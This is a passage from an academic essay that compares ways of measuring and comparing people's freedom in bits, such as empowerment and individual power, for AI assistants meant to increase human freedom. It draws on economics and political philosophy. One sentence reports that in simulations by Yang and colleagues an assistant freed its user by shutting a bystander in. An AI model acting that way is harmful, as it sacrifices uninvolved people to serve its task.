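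If Ada and Ben can each reach any square of their grids in one step, the recursion gives Ada 7.70 bits and Ben 5.72. Nearly all of the 2-bit gap remains because Ada's states are still smaller than his.

Next, suppose the model also records whether it is raining, which nobody controls and which has a chance of one half. Ben's 64 squares become 128 states, but his chance of attaining each is only one half, so his individual power falls from 5.72 bits to 4.75, while his empowerment stays the same. With this version of individual power, an assistant that tracked more random events around Ben would rate him as less powerful.

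The result also depends on how finely the model divides time. Suppose Ada and Ben can't affect anything, and each faces a long, fixed sequence of future states. Their empowerment is zero. The recursion counts each future state as a goal that they are certain to attain, so if the model has one state per hour, each has up to 2.40 bits. If Ada's states are instead one minute apart, with her discount still equivalent to 0.9 per hour, she has up to 8.16 bits, while Ben still has up to 2.40. An assistant using $P$ with $\xi=1$ would then give Ben's next bit more than 50 times the weight of hers, though neither can affect anything.

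If every state counts as a goal, the measure depends on how the model divides the world into states instead of on a list of goals. A fixed list of events is more robust. The chance that Ada gets to the kitchen stays the same whether the model divides the kitchen into 10 states or 1,000, as long as it predicts her movements equally well. The best reason to prefer individual power to empowerment for comparing people is that it puts most of the decisions about what counts as different in one list that people can read and dispute, instead of spreading them across grids, sensors and noise levels.

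### Bounds between the measures

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the number of bits that an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happened while she pursued it. They prove that

$$B\le\text{goal revelation}\le\mathfrak{E},$$

where $\mathfrak{E}$ is her empowerment over whole paths and $B$ is a minimum that rises with her individual power. With $N$ possible goals and individual power $I_h$ between 0 and $\log_2 N$,

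$$B=\frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\,I_h+\Big(1-\frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\Big)\log_2\frac{N-2^{I_h}}{N-1}.$$

The lower bound assumes that no path attains two goals and that the observer starts with no idea which goal the person has. Someone who usually gets what she wants reveals her goal, because an observer who guesses that she wanted whatever she got will often be right. The bound converts the rate of correct guesses into bits.

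The converse doesn't hold. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that gives a person what she wants 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wiring is swapped so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the observer learns just as much, but she never gets what she wants. Empowerment doesn't change either, since relabelling outcomes never affects it. Individual power, however, falls without limit as her chance of getting what she wants goes to zero, provided the model assumes she keeps pressing the same buttons.

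They also compared the quantities in 50,000 simulated states, 50 from each of 1,000 random environments, and the bounds held in all of them. In every state, a rational person chose once among 8 actions, which led to 5 possible outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the minimum $B$ 0.27.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each quantity. The average rank agreement between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.75, where 1 means the same order, so about seven in eight pairs of states were in the same order in both rankings. The same state ranked first in both 57.8 percent of the time. Agreement between empowerment and $B$ was lower, at 0.58. Since all the states had the same number of goals, ranking them by $B$ is the same as ranking them by individual power, so 0.58 is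 also the agreement between empowerment and individual power.

These simulations compare different states for one person, not different people. Every state had the same numbers of actions and goals, with no useless switches or swapped wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this favours agreement, and they found less agreement when they increased the numbers of actions and outcomes. An assistant comparing two people would also have to handle goal lists of different lengths. If Ada and Ben both have 5 bits of individual power, but her list has 256 goals and his has 64, the formula gives a minimum empowerment of 2.01 bits for Ben and 0.46 bits for Ada.

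## Whether one person can be said to have more freedom than another

Economists and political philosophers debated whether one person can have more freedom than another long before anyone proposed that an AI should increase people's freedom. Some answered by counting options, and one measured freedom in bits. Their critics replied that counting options is meaningless without judging which ones matter.

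### Counting the options on a menu

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus, meaning sets of options from which a person picks one. They started from three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them leaves any choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

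These axioms allow only one ranking of menus, by the number of options. Tea alone ties with coffee alone, so a choice of tea or milk ties with a choice of coffee or milk. Milk alone ties with juice alone, so a choice of coffee or milk ties with a choice of coffee or juice. A choice of tea or milk therefore ties with a choice of coffee or juice, and the same steps work for menus of any size.

The axiom about adding options causes the problem, because it makes trivial variants count as full options. Suppose Ada can travel only by train and Ben only by blue taxi, so their menus tie. If a red taxi becomes available to both, the menus must still tie, although Ada can now choose between a train and a taxi and Ben only between two colours of taxi.

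When each option leads to a single outcome that the sensor can distinguish from the others, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu do, by counting options. If Ben's options differ only in the colour of the taxi, a sensor that ignores colour gives him zero bits. This keeps trivial variants from counting as extra freedom, but only because whoever set up the sensor had already decided that colour doesn't matter.

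The axioms also produce only a ranking. Both the logarithm and the square of the count satisfy them, so they don't determine whether Ada gains more than Ben. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work on the measurement of freedom, Carter (2021) explains why a ranking is enough for many economists but not for theorists of justice. Someone who believes in equal freedom has to say which of two unequal societies is closer to equality, and for that she needs amounts of freedom that she can compare between people.

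*Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (Carter 2004) also argues that a person can have freedom without having freedom of choice, and that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflate the two. Someone with one open road is free to take it but has nothing to choose between. Empowerment measures freedom of choice, so if only one outcome is possible for Ada, she has zero bits, whether that outcome is a day in bed or a day at the sea.

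### Suppes and the entropy of elections

Researchers had tried to borrow a measure of freedom from communication theory at least as early as *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom* (1979). Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, took the proportions $p_i$ in which people actually chose the alternatives and used their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

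as the measure of freedom. For $n$ alternatives it is highest, at $\log_2 n$, when people divide evenly between them.

By this measure, the freest American presidential elections by popular vote were those of 1860 and 1912, at 1.87 bits each, the same uncertainty as an even split among about 3.7 candidates. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964, at 0.98 bits. In 1860, nearly four million people in the United States were enslaved and had no vote, but the entropy depends only on how the votes cast were divided.

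Suppes's bits therefore differ from the bits of empowerment. If two candidates campaign freely and one wins 90 percent of the vote, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but every voter could have marked either name and so had 1 bit of control over her own ballot. Entropy can also exceed empowerment. If voters split evenly, the entropy is 1 bit, but a single ballot almost never changes who wins, so each voter has almost no empowerment over the result.

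Suppes concedes that the complaint about landslides has some merit, but replies that studying the campaign would usually lead to the same conclusions as studying the results, which provide much better data. That may be true of elections, but it is doubtful for individuals. He considers it obvious that shoppers who hunt for bargains have more freedom than customers who are loyal to one brand. But a loyal customer can buy another brand tomorrow, just as Ada can leave her armchair, so Suppes has mistaken a habit for a constraint.

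The economist Ken Binmore raised a version of the taxi problem with Suppes, asking what happens if two candidates are politically identical. Suppes's solution is to list the characteristics that matter, each of which a candidate either has or lacks. With $m$ characteristics there are $2^m$ types of candidate, and he takes the entropy over types. Two identical candidates then count as one type, so an election between them scores zero. The list of characteristics serves the same purpose as a list of tracked variables, and someone has to choose what goes on it.

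He also suggests weighting the types by importance, with $t$ types and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2(p_i\,t\,w_i).$$

This formula gives higher scores to votes for less important types. With two types weighted 0.9 and 0.1, an election in which everybody votes for the unimportant type scores 2.32 bits, while one in which everybody votes for the important type scores −0.85. Neither election involves any uncertainty, yet the first scores higher than an even split. The formula should account for importance, but not by multiplying inside the logarithm.

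Suppes argued that equal bits should mean equal freedom, even across quite different kinds of choice. He used records of 264 people picking among eight soft drinks and of about 7,500 American car purchases, sorted into three domestic makers and foreign cars. For each market he calculated the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about a buyer's next purchase given the last one. It was 1.85 bits for the drinks and 1.84 bits for the cars.

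By the early 1970s, mathematicians had proved that random processes of this kind with the same entropy rate (and, if they cycle, the same period) are equivalent in a strong sense, because a code can translate the history of one into the history of the other so that matching events always have the same probability. Suppes takes equal freedom to mean this equivalence. As he acknowledges, his data fit the theory only roughly, because it assumes markets that run forever without changing. More importantly, the code ignores what the events are, so it may match a switch from one cola to another with a switch from a Ford to a foreign car. The theorem therefore shows that two markets are equally unpredictable, but not whether the choices in them matter equally.

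### Traffic lights and religion

Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, argued against the idea that freedom is simply the absence of interference by other people. He compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Tirana probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Most Londoners meet traffic lights every day, whereas only a minority worship in public, mostly once a week. So if we count restricted acts, the lights restrict more than the ban does, and Albania is the freer country. Taylor thinks nobody could seriously believe this. We regard the ban as a grave loss of freedom and the lights as hardly a loss because religion matters to people in a way that driving through a junction doesn't.

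The argument applies to bits too. Suppose a Londoner meets ten traffic lights a day, and each one takes away a choice between stopping and driving on. Under a measure that counts whole paths, she loses 70 bits over a week. If she would otherwise choose each week among seven places of worship and staying at home, she would lose only 3 bits to a ban on public worship. A designer would have to count each bit of religious choice more than 23 times as heavily as a bit of driving for the ban to come out as the greater loss.

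Taylor also argues that if a person's freedom depends on which of her purposes are significant, she can be wrong about how free she is, because she can be wrong about her own purposes. On his view, spite makes someone less free if it keeps wrecking a friendship she values. Many liberals accept the point about traffic lights but not this one, because it would let somebody else claim to know better than she does whether she is free. An assistant that weighted people's options by significance would be making that claim whenever its weights differed from theirs.

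### Carter's reply: extent and value are separate

*Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* (Carter, 1995) distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom. *A measure of freedom* (Carter, 1999) defends the second idea. Liberals who call for more freedom, or equal freedom, believe that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things people are free to do, which Carter calls non-specific value. If freedom has this value, then how much of it people have must matter, and weighting options by their worth measures something other than that amount.

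On this view, Taylor is right that the Albanians lost the more valuable freedom, but how much freedom they had overall is a separate question. Carter thinks both the value of particular freedoms and the overall amount matter. He agrees with the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka that if we measured freedom only by its value, talk of amounts of freedom would be redundant, because we could just discuss how valuable each freedom is.

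A defender of counting can also argue that Taylor undercounts the restrictions a religious ban imposes. A government that bans religion has to break up meetings, seize books, close buildings and watch people's homes, which restricts far more movement than keeping people from services does. Carter argues that purely physical measurement agrees with ordinary judgments more often than people expect. But the comparison then depends on how the police enforce the ban. Taylor could imagine a ban that restricted only worship, and most people would still think it worse than the traffic lights.

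Actions are also hard to count because they have no natural units. Opening a door can be one action or a thousand small ones, and the same movement can be described as "opening the door", "leaving early" or "letting the cat out". Carter identifies actions by the space and time they occupy. He lays one fixed grid over space and time and counts the regions that a person's body, and the things she moves, could occupy without anyone preventing it. Describing the same movement in a new way then doesn't change the count. Because some actions rule out others, he considers sets of actions that she could perform together, and how likely it is that nobody would prevent them.

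Hillel Steiner, another philosopher who measures freedom physically, divides the number of unprevented actions by the total number of unprevented and prevented actions. If a museum opens five days a week, a visitor's freedom to be there on a given day is $5/(5+2)$, or about 0.71.

The grid's units should be smaller than any movement we want the measurement to register. Critics object that this gives no independent reason for any particular size. Carter's defenders answer that the size rarely matters. For example, suppose a prisoner in a straitjacket can move only his thumb, while a free man can do everything except move his broken thumb. On any grid fine enough to register a thumb's movement, the free man has far more freedom.

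The economist Robert Sugden raised a related objection, that every way of measuring action reflects some view of what is valuable. Carter grants that this may be so. He claims only that the definition of overall freedom should contain no ethical terms, and he allows ethical reasons for choosing that definition. Empowerment meets this condition because its formula, $\log_2 k$, contains no ethical terms. A designer can therefore truthfully call the formula value-free even if she chose its grid because of what she cares about.

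### Does a common grid work for bits?

Carter's grid is the same for everybody, so adopting it would at least remove the 2-bit gap between Ada's and Ben's identical rooms. If Ben can reach four times as many squares as Ada, he can still reach four times as many on any finer grid that divides the squares evenly. Bits are logarithms of these counts, so a finer grid preserves the difference between their figures but not the ratio, and whether Ben counts as 1.5 times as free as Ada depends on the grid.

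The common grid works less well when people control different numbers of things. Suppose Ada can go anywhere in a garden of 1,024 square metres. Ben is confined to a room of 16 square metres, but he can also put a box on any square, including his own. The squares are the same size for both of them.

| Side of each square | Ada, garden | Ben, room and box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 bits | 8 bits |
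| 50 cm | 12 | 12 |
| 25 cm | 14 | 16 |

Each time the side of the squares is halved, a person gains 2 bits for each thing they can place independently, so Ben eventually passes Ada. Counting combinations without the logarithm gives the same reversal, so Carter's own measure has this problem too if it counts positions of the box and of Ben together. His advice to make units smaller favors whoever can place more things independently, so on a fine enough grid, a prisoner with a few loose objects counts as having more freedom than a free person with empty hands.

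Losses of empowerment can be compared more reliably, because changing the size of the squares shifts a person's figure by the same amount before and after the loss. Barring people from three quarters of their space reduces Ada's empowerment by 2 bits and Ben's, with his box, by 4 bits, whatever the size of the squares.

A physical grid generally has trouble measuring diversity. It handles the taxis well, because two colours of taxi on the same road pass through the same places while a train goes elsewhere. But the pencil marks for two different votes are only a few centimetres apart on a ballot paper, so the grid barely distinguishes them. Carter can count the later effects of each mark, as far as the best-informed person could foresee them, and he argues that this sort of approach matches our judgments about diversity. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique,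 argues that it does not match them.

Carter's grid describes the physical world, whereas a sensor describes only what it can register. His answer carries over only if the assistant uses one external sensor for everyone, which means dropping the original rule that a person's empowerment includes only effects she can perceive. When Ada loses her sight, her freedom in Carter's sense stays the same as long as nobody prevents her from moving, but her empowerment on her own sensor falls. More generally, Carter measures freedom from obstacles that other people impose, whereas empowerment falls in the same way whether a person is ill, poor, locked in or surrounded by clutter.

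The two approaches also differ in how they treat what a person knows. Suppose Ben is in a room with a keypad on the door, has one try and doesn't know the seven-digit code. One of the ten million codes would let him out. In a model that lists every code as an action, he can therefore reach two outcomes, inside and outside, and has 1 bit. Somebody who knows the code also has 1 bit, because the maximization treats Ben as if he knew where each action leads. A defender of Carter's approach can say that Ben is free to leave with a probability of one in ten million, which sounds much more sensible. To get a similar answer in bits, the model would have to replace the list of codes with a single action, guessing.

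Carter has another reason to look only at external obstacles. He thinks equal respect sometimes requires what he calls opacity, which means that a state should not assess how good citizens are at the thinking and choosing that make them moral agents, as long as they meet a minimum threshold of ability. A measure of external freedom satisfies this requirement, but individual power doesn't when it depends on an assistant's estimate that Ben chooses less consistently than Ada. Carter allows that opacity may not suit every relationship, and care for somebody with dementia is an obvious exception. But the requirement is a serious objection to a public service that divides help according to such estimates.

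### Robbins and the Brahmin

Economists had a similar dispute about utility. Lionel Robbins, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), retold a story about an official in India who explained to a Brahmin that utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but thought no observation could prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, and that economists should present it as one.

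A claim can be hard to test without being meaningless, and some economists think this kind of caution did more harm than good. Logical positivism is the doctrine that only testable or purely logical statements have meaning. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) argues that mid-twentieth-century economists applied it with far too little thought, and that this discouraged work on social welfare.

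Freedom is easier to compare than happiness in one respect, because anyone can watch which squares Ada reaches, while the Brahmin's capacity for happiness is inside his head. If two observers agree on the grid, the horizon and the tracked variables, they can measure whether she has more bits than Ben. Robbins's problem returns when they disagree about the grid. In the example with the garden and the box, both observers know every physical fact and still disagree about who has more freedom. An observer who counts each of Ben's bits ten times is making the Brahmin's claim. Tracking ten times as many things around Ben has much the same effect, but the observer doesn't have to claim anything.

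### Three positions

A sceptic can deny that there is any fact about which of two people has more freedom. Her best evidence is the garden and the box, since no fact makes one size of square correct. She can still accept comparisons in which one person can do everything the other can and more, because that person comes out ahead or tied under any settings applied to both. Such cases are very rare. Even a free person lacks some of a prisoner's options, such as sleeping in the prisoner's cell tonight. *Measuring freedom, and its value*, a thesis on these questions, warns that if nobody can measure freedom, the statement that free people are freer than slaves is false or meaningless, which is a serious problem for the sceptic. A sceptic about figures in bits would compare a person only with herself, before and after some change, so the assistant would have no basis for choosing between Ada's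 floor and Ben's.

Taylor holds that there is a fact about who has more freedom, but that finding it takes judgments of value. The best support for his view is that people confidently compare freedom in Britain and Albania without relying much on counting anything. If he is right, an unweighted figure in bits doesn't measure freedom, and a designer has to say which variables or goals matter before taking the logarithm. Matthew Kramer, a philosopher of freedom, proposes a compromise that starts with the physical extent of freedom and then applies multipliers to reflect value. Carter objects that the multipliers still come from the worth of particular freedoms. The larger they get, the less the bits affect the result, until the assistant might as well compare the values directly.

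One could also hold that whether one person has more freedom than another is a fact only relative to a stated purpose. In the museum example, someone who asks on how many days a visitor can go needs units of a day, and someone who asks how much of the collection he can see needs hours and rooms. Both questions have definite answers, but neither answer measures the visitor's freedom in general. Likewise, Ada has more freedom than Ben to go for a walk, for which measuring to the nearest metre is precise enough, but Ben may have more freedom to arrange objects. On this view, a figure in bits would always come with its settings and the reason for them, for example that Ada has 2 bits fewer than Ben for moving about the house within ten minutes, to the nearest metre. A designer could also try every setting that suits the purpose and claim that one person has more freedom only if every setting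 gives that result.

The main objection to the purpose-relative view comes from Carter's work. People value freedom as such partly because nobody knows what they will want later, and a list of purposes covers only what somebody has already thought of. An assistant with one free afternoon must also weigh purposes against each other to choose between helping Ada walk and helping Ben arrange things. That is a judgment of value, so Taylor's point still holds. Even so, the purpose-relative view suits measurement in bits better than either alternative, because nobody can calculate a figure in bits without choosing settings, and a stated purpose gives people something to dispute when they think the settings are wrong. The choice of purpose makes almost no difference for the prisoner in the straitjacket, but it may decide who gets the help when two people in ordinary homes have figures that differ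 by a bit or two.

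## Proposed common measures and what each leaves unsettled

Ada's and Ben's identical rooms score 8 bits and 6 bits because the assistant uses half-metre squares for her and one-metre squares for him. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to put two people's figures on a common scale or to do without one, mostly for comparing utility. All of them deal with the 2-bit gap in some way, but when Ada and Ben really differ, they lead the assistant to help different people.

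### One model for everyone

The simplest remedy is to use the same grid, sensor, horizon and tracked variables for everybody. Ada and Ben then both have 6 bits on a one-metre grid, or both have 8 on a half-metre grid. Whatever the aggregation rule, differences in settings can't implicitly give one person more weight than another. Each person should still have their own action set, since a standard list of actions would hide what a lift does for someone in a wheelchair.

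Tracking the same variables for both people means either discarding some or collecting more. The assistant tracks six joystick-controlled variables for Ada and two for Ben. If it keeps only the two tracked for both, a steadier joystick adds 2 bits for each person, but repairing stuck blinds adds nothing for either. If it tracks all six for both, the joystick adds 6 bits for each person and repairing the blinds adds 3. That would require installing sensors in Ben's home, and he may have kept his blinds offline on purpose.

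Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, needs a list of possible goals. They expect that an AI could derive these from large language models trained on statistical data about people in general, without data on what a particular person might want. Using this shared source would stop Ada's records from lengthening her list. But goals that many people write about would probably be divided more finely than rare ones, and their only condition on the list, that every state of the world belongs to at least one goal, doesn't prevent this.

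A shared model can still be unfair to people with different bodies. Suppose the model tracks where each person's hand ends up. Illness confines Ada to bed, where she can place a pen to within 10 centimetres on a tray half a metre square. Ben can walk around his room. The assistant could either give Ada a brace that improves her precision to 5 centimetres or open a second room for Ben.

| Shared grid | Brace for Ada | Second room for Ben |
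|---|---|---|
| One-metre squares | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Five-centimetre squares | 2 bits | 1 bit |

An assistant that adds up bits opens the room if it uses the coarse grid and supplies the brace if it uses the fine one, though it treats Ada and Ben alike in both cases. A grid fine enough for the most delicate movement in the group would protect Ada here, but it would also favour people who can place many things independently. Carter's common division of space and time has the same problem. A single model is still easier to dispute than a separate one for each person, because everyone can object to the same grid.

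### Rescaling from each person's worst to best

Instead of changing the model, the assistant could rescale each person's figure between the worst and best situations she might be in:

$$z_i=\frac{E_i-E_i^{\text{worst}}}{E_i^{\text{best}}-E_i^{\text{worst}}}.$$

Suppose the worst case is a quarter of the room and the best is two rooms. Ada's figure then runs from 6 to 9 bits and Ben's from 4 to 7. She has 8 and he has 6, so both are 2/3 of the way from worst to best. Subtracting the worst figure removes any shift, and dividing by the range removes any scale factor, so the assistant doesn't need to know either.

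Economists call the version for utility the zero–one rule. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended it in a 1995 article. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) presents his argument through a summary that a language model wrote and Hausman called accurate. On the theory he considers, a person's welfare consists only in how far she gets what she prefers, and her utility only records her place in her own ranking. Two people who both have their top preference must then be equally well off, because nothing in the theory could place one above the other. The same is true of two people at the bottom. Hausman argues that if the scale has a top and a bottom, taking the theory literally commits us to the zero–one rule, whether or not the rule is fair.

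Hausman doesn't like the results, and he treats them as a reason to give up the preference theory. The economist Peter Hammond objected that if everybody gets 90 percent of their maximum, greedy people receive far more than undemanding ones. Hausman agrees that this is unfair but blames the theory. The philosopher James Griffin objected that people don't all reach the same peaks. Hausman answers that a "higher" peak brings in something besides preference satisfaction.

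Hausman's argument for equating people's best situations doesn't carry over to bits. On a shared grid, someone whose best situation lets her reach 64 squares can do more than someone whose best lets her reach 4, so people can be compared by more than their place in their own ranges. An assistant that rescales bits needs another reason, such as fairness or ignorance of how the settings differ.

A rescaled figure in bits also doesn't measure how satisfied someone is. In the usual version of the rule, which Sevilla (2009) sets out in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, a person's position comes from her choices between gambles. Suppose Ada would give up her one room only for a gamble with at least a 90 percent chance of two rooms, and otherwise a quarter of a room. Her position is then 0.9, whereas bits put her at 2/3. Sevilla rejects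 the rule even for preferences. If one person is depressed and another is happy, but each has the life they would choose above all others, the rule implies that they are equally well off and that the depression is irrelevant.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply to Hausman, Weintraub disputes that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also argues that if a conception of the good had to yield ethically acceptable comparisons between people, other plausible conceptions would fail too. So trouble with such comparisons may not be enough to discredit a measure.

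The rule also gives a person with little to gain as much weight as one with a lot. Suppose the assistant measures both people on the same one-metre grid. Ada always has her 64 squares and may also get a balcony of 16, so her figure runs from 6 bits to 6.32. Ben has 4 squares when his room is cluttered and 64 when it is clear, so his figure runs from 2 bits to 6. Opening the balcony moves Ada's rescaled figure from 0 to 1, while clearing all but one of Ben's squares moves his from 0 to 0.994. An assistant that adds up rescaled figures would therefore open the balcony if it could do only one. Grilo makes the same complaint about the rule for utility, which implies that a bacterium's progress from its worst state to its best counts as much as a human's. Klyubin and colleagues meant empowerment to apply to bacteria as well as people, so rescaled bits would have the same implication.

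The extremes are a modeling choice as well. If the assistant thinks Ben could have four rooms and Ada only two, Ben scores 1/2 and Ada still scores 2/3, although their rooms are identical. If the worst case is defined as confinement to one square of a person's own grid, it is zero bits for both people. Ada then scores 8/9 and Ben 6/7, which brings back part of the original gap. The grids cancel only if the extremes are the same physical situations for both people.

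Hausman sets the extremes at the best and worst things a person has conceived of, whether or not they are feasible. He concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss then come out worse off. Feasible extremes can instead make a person look too well off. In the two-storey house where Ada uses a wheelchair, suppose her worst is a single square, or 0 bits. If the assistant takes her present 6 bits as her best, she scores 1 and it has no reason to install a lift. If it counts the lift as feasible, her best is 7 bits and she scores 6/7. If the assistant helps the worst-off first, rescaling by what is feasible therefore favours people whose models include ambitious improvements.

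### Equalizing the spread

The zero–one rule uses only the two ends of each person's range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* for equalizing the variance instead, which depends on every situation. They write mostly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend the method for comparing people too. Their aim is "equal say", meaning that no one's scale should give them more influence over decisions than anyone else.

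Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations. Ada has 4 bits in half of them and 8 in the other half. Ben has 6 bits in 98 of them, 4 in one and 8 in one. Both range from 4 to 8 bits, so the zero–one rule gives their bits equal weight. Ada's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2 bits and Ben's is about 0.28, so equalizing the variance makes a bit for Ben count about seven times as much as a bit for Ada.

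Cotton-Barratt and colleagues support this with a geometric argument. They treat each person's figures as a point in space, with one coordinate per situation. Someone with the same figure in every situation has no influence on any decision, so they measure a person's say by the distance from her point to the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. They acknowledge that other kinds of distance give other rules. A separate argument about how often a person's vote would be decisive also gives a different rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal in the example.

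| What the method equalizes | Weight of Ben's bit relative to Ada's |
|---|---|
| Range | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 7 |
| Average difference between two situations | 25 |
| Average distance from the median | 50 |

They tentatively prefer the variance because both arguments support it in the forms they consider most natural. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the project, is more pessimistic and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no clear winner. It adds that no such method can be immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator or passes over an option that would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

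The method needs a list of situations and a probability for each. Using only the options in the current decision is easy, but it can send the assistant round in circles. With two options, each person's figures take at most two values, so equalizing their variance gives everyone who cares an equal vote. Suppose Ada, Ben and their housemate Dora would have these figures after each of three jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
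|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dora | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Job 1 beats job 2 by two votes to one, job 2 beats job 3, and job 3 beats job 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method in this family can produce such cycles if it rescales within each decision. They prefer to rescale once, over all the decisions somebody might face, weighting each decision by how likely it seemed before any evidence came in. They admit this is much harder to use, but say they are looking for the standard that makes a decision right, not a procedure for making one. An assistant needs a procedure, and someone would have to supply the probabilities for it.

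Equalizing the spread of each person's figures removes differences in scale but leaves any constant shift between people. That is enough for a rule that adds up gains. A rule that helps the worst-off first also needs each person's average subtracted, which makes everyone's average zero. Someone who has spent his life in a cell would then look no worse off, on average, than someone who has lived freely. Equalizing the spread also favours people whose figures rarely change, who may be bedridden or very secure.

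### Ranking only where the models agree

An assistant can also decline to rank people when their order depends on the model's settings. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that economists had mostly assumed that welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all, and he worked out the cases in between. To apply his idea to bits, the assistant would list every reasonable model and say that one person has more empowerment than another only if that is true in all of them.

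Suppose the squares may be one metre or half a metre wide. Ada and Ben each have one room, which gives each of them 6 bits with the larger squares and 8 with the smaller ones. Carl has eight such rooms, which gives him 9 or 11 bits. Carl has more than Ada even if the assistant uses the larger squares for him and the smaller ones for her. Ada and Ben can't be ranked, because either could have more depending on which squares the assistant uses for each.

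The method can rank more pairs if the same model must be used for both people. Someone with two rooms has between 7 and 9 bits, which overlaps Ada's range, but on any shared grid that person has exactly 1 bit more than Ada. Ada and Ben tie on any shared grid. With this requirement, the only remaining disputes are about which shared model to use.

An assistant can sometimes choose between actions when it knows people's scale factors only roughly. In the cluttered rooms, it can add 1 bit for Ada or 2 for Ben, and using a different grid for either person doesn't change these gains. To raise the scaled total the most, it should help Ben as long as Ada's scale factor is less than twice his. If Ada's horizon might make her bits count three times as much as Ben's, the assistant can't tell whom to help.

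When a comparison doesn't rank two people, the assistant needs another way to decide. It can't treat them as equal, because Ada overlaps with the owner of two rooms, who overlaps with an owner of four, who overlaps with Carl, yet Carl clearly has more than Ada. If the assistant does nothing, it favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. It could toss a coin or ask Ada and Ben.

Whoever decides which models are reasonable also has a lot of power, because adding a model can remove a ranking but never create one. If somebody adds a model that divides the floor into ten-centimetre squares, Ada might have 12.6 bits, and the assistant can no longer rank Carl above her, although he has eight times her floor space.

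### No one's figure may fall

Economists who doubted that anyone could compare different people's utilities often relied on a unanimity rule that goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this rule, as *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* states it, we can call a change a social improvement only if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. An assistant that followed it would look only at whether each person's figure rises or falls, so adding a constant to someone's figure or multiplying it by a positive factor wouldn't matter.

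In the simulated worlds of Yang and colleagues, an assistant freed its user by shutting a bystander in. The rule would forbid that and still allow the assistant to free the user by stepping out of the way. But in a shared space, nearly every action lowers somebody's empowerment. Suppose Ben is in a room of 64 squares, and two people can't stand on the same square. If the assistant lets Ada in, Ben can reach only 63 squares and his empowerment falls by 0.02 bits, so the rule forbids letting her in. The problem gets worse with more people. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of lowering any given person's empowerment, independently of the others, it lowers nobody's 81 percent of the time with two people, 35 percent with ten and 0.5 percent with fifty.

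Allowing each person a small loss, such as 0.1 bits, makes the rule usable but means that bits must again be compared between people. If the assistant looks twice as far ahead for Ada as for Ben and counts whole paths, her losses in bits are twice as large, so she reaches the limit after half as much harm. Even with no losses allowed, the rule depends on what each person's model includes. Ben's coarse grid leaves out his handrails, so the rule lets the assistant remove them but not Ada's, which her model includes.

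The rule also needs a baseline. If an illness will reduce what Ada can do next month whatever the assistant does, no action can keep her empowerment from falling below its current level. The assistant could instead compare each action with doing nothing, but then it has to predict what would happen in that case, and the rule protects that outcome, whatever it is. People who already have a lot of empowerment benefit most, since the assistant can never take a little from them to give someone else much more.

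Heitzig and Potham mention a similar-sounding constraint, under which a robot could pursue some other goal as long as $L$, their long-term measure of everyone's power, never decreases or never falls below its starting value. They warn that there may be no plan that satisfies it. The constraint also lets one person lose power if another gains enough, because $L$ is built from $P$, which adds up a term $2^{-\xi I_i}$ for each person.

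Measuring two people on different grids can permit an action that a shared grid would forbid. With $\xi=1$ and only the present counted, Ada's 8 bits on a finer grid and Ben's 6 bits give terms of $1/256$ and $4/256$. Taking half of Ada's floor, 32 square metres, doubles her term. The constraint still holds if Ben's term drops to $3/256$, which takes only about 21 more square metres for him. On a shared grid, both terms are $1/64$, and doubling Ada's uses up the whole permitted total. Ben's term would then have to fall to zero, which no gain for him could achieve.

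### Weights chosen by the people affected

Every remedy so far requires somebody to choose a grid, a pair of extremes, a list of situations, a set of reasonable models or a baseline. The people who live with the assistant could make the choice themselves, as weights that everyone can see. Few people could say what a bit should count for, but they could agree on a reference change in ordinary terms, such as doubling the number of things a person can choose from. The assistant would then set each person's weight so that this change counts the same for everyone:

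$$w_i=\frac{1}{\text{bits that the reference change adds for person }i}.$$

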